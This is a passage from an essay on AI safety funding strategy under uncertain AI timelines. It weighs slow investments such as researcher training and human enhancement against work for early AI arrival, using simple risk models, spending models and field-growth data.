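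Waiting for a clear sign of acceleration isn't a reliable way to choose between these plans. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. If each gain leads to another 60% as large, the gains shrink toward zero, and a one-point gain eventually adds up to 2.5 points. If each leads to another 110% as large, the gains keep growing, but the second is only slightly bigger than the first. Progress could therefore become self-sustaining before anyone noticed, and fast progress could also have other causes.

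Even a plan to leave slow work to future AI requires some early work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialist data and writing well-defined questions now, so that AI can help as soon as it is capable enough. A government that wants AI to design safety tests in 2030 could also start training the people who will judge those tests, since someone who begins a doctorate in 2027 may not be ready until 2031 or later.

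## What neglecting slow investments costs

Suppose a government could train people to judge AI safety tests by 2032, but puts it off and has them ready in 2037. The delay does harm only if transformative AI arrives between those dates and the trained people would have made the difference. In general,

added risk = chance that transformative AI arrives in the gap × chance that the remedy would have worked

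The gap is the time between when the remedy could have been ready and when it is ready. The formula assumes that AI would cause a disaster without the remedy, so someone who puts the chance of that at 50% should halve the result.

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* gives the example of an earlier start that would produce a lasting solution in year 40 instead of year 50. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance that AI has not arrived is 12.9% after forty years and 7.7% after fifty, so the chance that it arrives in between is about 5%. At 10% a year, that chance is about 1%. Benson-Tilsen counts these figures as reductions in risk, which is right only if the solution is certain to work. If enhanced researchers had a 10% chance of solving the problem, the ten-year delay would add 0.5 percentage points of risk at the lower hazard rate and 0.1 at the higher one.

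If the disaster would kill everyone, even 0.1 percentage points of risk means about 8 million expected deaths. That is a good reason to take the delay seriously, but the same money might prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere.

This delay does the most harm at a hazard of a little over 2% a year, when AI has about an 8% chance of arriving in the gap. That chance falls to 4% at a hazard of 0.5%, because AI will probably arrive after year 50. Someone who expects AI extremely late therefore has plenty of reason to do the work eventually but little reason to hurry.

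### How much a few years could be worth

In practice nobody knows how long a remedy will take. Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) allows for this by averaging over the possibilities. If *f*(*t*) is the probability density that the plan takes *t* years, and *F* gives the chance that AI has arrived by a certain date, then starting at *s*₁ instead of *s*₂ reduces the risk by

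∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

He applies this to a plan that begins when a method of enhancement becomes available. For 20 years, the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment. They then go through ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average. The plan takes 40 years on average and usually between 30 and 54.

The table gives his results for a 5% hazard and the results of applying the same model to a 10% hazard. The figures are percentage points of risk.

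| When the method becomes available | Risk avoided at 5% hazard | Risk avoided at 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years instead of 10 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| In 5 years instead of 15 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| In 10 years instead of 15 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| In 10 years instead of 20 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the model is arguably optimistic, because the enhanced people in it almost always solve alignment within fifty years. If they had a 10% chance of success, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large. He also treats the arrival of AI and the progress of the plan as independent, but they may not be. For example, better AI could speed up both AI research and genetics.

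He also admits that it may not be possible to bring the plan forward by five or ten years. This matters because a funder can take credit only for the years their money saves. According to the *FAQ*, the technology for lowering children's risk of disease is almost identical to the technology for raising their intelligence, so parents, companies and medical funders will pay for much of it anyway. If they would have it ready in fifteen years and a charity cuts that to fourteen, the charity reduces the risk by about 0.3 percentage points at a 5% hazard, or by 0.03 points if it has a 10% chance of success.

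### What slow work costs if AI comes early

Money and people used for slow work aren't available to prepare for AI arriving early. The funder in the earlier example can pay for one project now and another in five years. Her early-arrival project would cut the risk by 3 percentage points if AI came within five years, but would do nothing after that. Her slow project would cut the risk by 10 points if it finished before AI arrived. Funding either one first reduces the expected benefit of the other.

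| What she loses | Hazard 5% a year | Hazard 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Early-arrival project, if she starts with slow work | 0.68 points | 1.23 points |
| Ten-year project, if it has to wait | 1.35 points | 1.43 points |
| Forty-year project, if it has to wait | 0.29 points | 0.06 points |

She should therefore start with the ten-year project at either hazard and leave the forty-year project for later. Doubling the hazard hardly changes the cost of delaying the ten-year project because two effects nearly cancel out. AI becomes more likely to arrive before the project could finish, but also more likely to arrive during the five-year gap if it hasn't arrived already.

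The break-even point follows from a simple rule. If *h* is the hazard and *L* the slow project's lag, she should start with the early-arrival project when

effect of early-arrival project > effect of slow project × (1 − *h*)^*L*

The chance that AI arrives within a given five years affects both losses equally, so it cancels out, and the only probability that matters is the slow project's chance of being finished in time. At a 5% hazard, a ten-year project that would cut the risk by 10 points should go first unless the early-arrival project would cut it by more than 6 points. At a 10% hazard, that threshold is 3.5 points. For the forty-year project, the thresholds are 1.3 and 0.15 points.

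Forethought estimated in a research note that a future saved from AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Adjusting for this would raise the ten-year project's threshold from 6 points to about 8 or 9. It shouldn't raise the threshold for the forty-year project, because the note's estimates for 2045 are no higher than for 2027.

The 3- and 10-point figures are invented, and nobody has measured either effect for a real project. The example also assumes that work on early arrival is worthless after five years. If Greenblatt is right that most of that work will still be useful later, the thresholds are too high.

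On the other hand, slow work takes nothing away from preparing for early arrival if the people doing it couldn't have helped with that anyway. A biologist who knows how to grow human eggs may have little to offer an AI company in 2028. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), said in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that many people can't help if AI comes in five years and should instead work on something that would help in twenty or fifty. A funder's money is easier to move than a biologist's skills, so the tradeoff between slow work and preparing for early arrival applies more to grants than to careers.

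### A model of how fast to spend

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models how quickly donors should spend a fixed sum on safety research when they don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research they need. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend and invest the rest. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research; otherwise, they can spend what is left on other good things.

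| Median date for AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Rising to a peak of about 3% a year |
| A hundred years away | Nothing for fifty years, then about 1% a year |

Earlier arrival therefore means faster spending, but even with a median arrival date only ten years away, the model has donors save most of their money for later. This is partly because it assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. An earlier version gave that money no value and had donors spend a much larger share each decade, in some conditions all of it. The low rates are therefore a good reason for saving only if donors expect to have valuable uses for money after AI has transformed the world.

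Among its many other simplifications, the model assumes that all donors act as one, that only one catastrophe is possible, and that nothing counts after two centuries. The most important one here is that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. If that were true, donors could buy research whenever they wanted it, and nobody would need to start training researchers ten years in advance. The model therefore shows the value of patient saving but leaves out the delays that make it urgent to start slow work early.

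A commenter asked what would happen if the scarce resource was people instead of money. Dickens suggested treating recruitment as the investment. He tried a case where the field has 1% of the capacity it needs, recruitment returns 20% a year and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan in the model was to only recruit until 2050, then spend about 30% of each decade's labour on research. In a version where researchers keep working for years, the best plan also began with three decades of only recruitment, though Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly.

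This result depends on growth continuing for an implausibly long time. At 20% a year, a field grows about 240-fold in thirty years, which would turn today's 600 technical safety researchers into more than 140,000. The plan also means that no one does safety research in the half of cases where AGI comes before 2050. The result shows how strongly rapid growth can favour recruitment, but the plan isn't sensible for a field that might have only five years before AGI.

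### How effort is divided now

To say that people neglect slow work, we would ideally know how much money and labour goes to projects that pay off in two years, ten years and thirty. No published figures seem to divide the field this way. The available data sort it by subject:

- *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* divides its 1,100 workers into technical and non-technical.
- *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, recommended for grants. AI received 86% of the $34 million total.
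- *A genealogy of AI safety* classifies events in the field's history. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

The last of these is the closest to evidence of neglect, but it counts events rather than money or people. If the total number of events rose more than elevenfold, there were more events in foundations and strategy than before, even though their share fell. Some technical safety work is also basic research that may take decades to become useful.

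Some slow work gets funding. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a 2025 grant of $441,613 for building the field of AI governance. Another, of $615,000, paid for research on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits, which could let a company prove something about its model without revealing the model. But grants are hard to sort by how quickly they pay off. Open Philanthropy also lists about $3 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which advises governments and companies on current decisions, where the benefits can come within months, and also trains people who may be useful for decades.

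The claim that slow work is neglected therefore rests on impressions. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he isn't sure whether the field is betting on early arrival, because it is hard to know everything people are working on. He had put the point more firmly earlier, in the January 2026 forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, where he suggested debating the claim that effective altruists "aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines".

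Benson-Tilsen is more confident but has no better data. He compares the 3,000th person in AI safety with the third in enhancement, but the whole safety field is estimated at 1,100 people, and several companies already work on related genetic technology. He may still be right that enhancement has far fewer people.

His 2023 post gives a reason to expect neglect even if everyone's forecast is correct. Each funder pays for the few projects at the top of their list. If all the funders share a forecast and don't check what the others fund, they will all choose quick projects, and a project that helps in thirty years will get no money. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

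Suppose ten funders have $1 million each. The first million spent on quick work does 10 units of good, the second does 5, the third 3.3, and so on. The first million spent on slow work does 3 units of good, and the second 1.5. If all ten choose quick work, they do 29.3 units of good. If two switch to slow work, the total is 31.7. The group loses only about 8% by ignoring slow work, but the tenth funder could have done three times as much good by being the only one to switch.

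This is a good explanation of how neglect could happen, but not evidence that it has. Funders talk to one another, and a large funder can see much of the field. A slow project may also lack money because several funders decided it wouldn't work.

### How the 2014 advice turned out

The last twelve years are a test of slow investment. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord advised people to focus mainly on growth, self-improvement and course setting for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. He relied partly on a survey with a median estimate of 2040 for roughly human-level AI.

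Transformative AI had not arrived by 2024, so work begun in 2014 that took ten years to pay off did so in time. Many forecasters now expect powerful AI well before 2040, but the advice didn't depend on the survey being exactly right, because a ten-year investment made in 2014 would still be useful if AI arrived in 2030.

One of Ord's examples of slow work that succeeded is Dafoe's attempt to found the field of AI governance, which has grown a great deal. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 organisations working on governance and other non-technical subjects. Its fitted growth rate of about 30% a year implies that only about 30 people did this work in 2014, compared with 500 now, though its method makes figures for early years unreliable.

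Another example is Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, *The Precipice*. He wasn't sure he should write it because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done, and says many people who work on the biggest risks tell him it inspired them. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another book, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

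Like Giving What We Can, these are successes that Ord chose, so they are weak evidence about the average slow project. Suppose a successful project does a hundred times as much good as quick work of the same cost, and a failed one does none. If one project in 50 succeeds, slow work is twice as good as quick work on average. If one in 200 does, it is half as good. The successes would look equally impressive in both cases. To know which case we are in, we would need a list of all the books, organisations and research fields that people started in 2014 for similar reasons, including those that failed.

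It is also hard to know how much of the growth came from early field-building. Growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public issue, and many of the people who joined then might have done so anyway. Early field-building probably still helped, since newcomers had organisations to join and researchers to learn from.

The other half of the advice, to delay specific research, also has some support. Nobody in 2014 could have studied the transformer or today's language models, because they didn't exist yet. A decade of research on the systems of the time might have needed a lot of revision, though some general ideas would have lasted.

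Readers raised good objections at the time. One commenter on Ord's post said that a movement needs real research to attract people who want to do research, and that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning can't. The commenter also warned that a movement might disband before using its saved resources. Another reader said that because the field was growing, one person could do a larger share of the total work by starting early, an argument Cotton-Barratt developed the following year.

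In January 2026, the forum's Toby Tremlett brought the post back and asked whether people should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One reader, Mjreard, thought the movement was still short of the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had repeatedly taken resources away from projects that were helping it grow. Ulf Graf thought more investment in growth might have been worthwhile and pointed to The School for Moral Ambition, an organisation that encourages people to choose careers that do good. Clara Torres Latorre said she based her answer largely on her view that people worried about early AI dominate the discussion more than their forecasts deserve. These few comments can't settle the question, but they don't suggest that people thought the movement had grown too much.

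### Skipped training and failed predictions

Neglecting slow investments can also affect people's careers in ways that a funder's calculation leaves out. Suppose someone with 35 working years left could spend six of them on training that doubles her yearly impact afterward, and that her work counts only until transformative AI arrives. If it doesn't arrive during her career, she loses 40% of her possible impact by skipping the training. If it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, her expected impact equals about 22 years of untrained work if she trains and 16 if she doesn't. At 10%, the figures are 9.1 and 8.8, so the training is still just worthwhile.

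Someone who skips the training because she assumes that AI will arrive in five years, when the real hazard is 5%, gives up more than a quarter of her expected impact. The loss is greater if she would also have trained others. Skipping the training could still be the better choice if early work counts for much more than later work, as in Levin's example. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have skipped training because they expected AI to arrive soon.

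Confident predictions of early arrival can also damage later work if they prove wrong. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because so many people heard about the *AI 2027* scenario and so many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment under the essay that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter worried that if the year passes quietly, people will dismiss the whole group as always wrong.

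Careful wording would reduce the damage. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is accurate for many forecasters and wouldn't look foolish in 2031 if transformative AI hadn't arrived. Too much caution can also do harm, because it can be right to warn people early about an unlikely event. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expected effective altruists to lose some credibility by overestimating how close AGI is, but thought that even a 10% chance that current methods lead to it would justify their work.

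Lost credibility would do the most harm if AI comes late, because slow projects need years of support from non-specialists. Suppose engineers finish a verification system in 2036 that governments would have had a 20% chance of adopting. If a decade of failed predictions has cut that chance to 10%, the system is worth half as much, even though the engineers finished on time.
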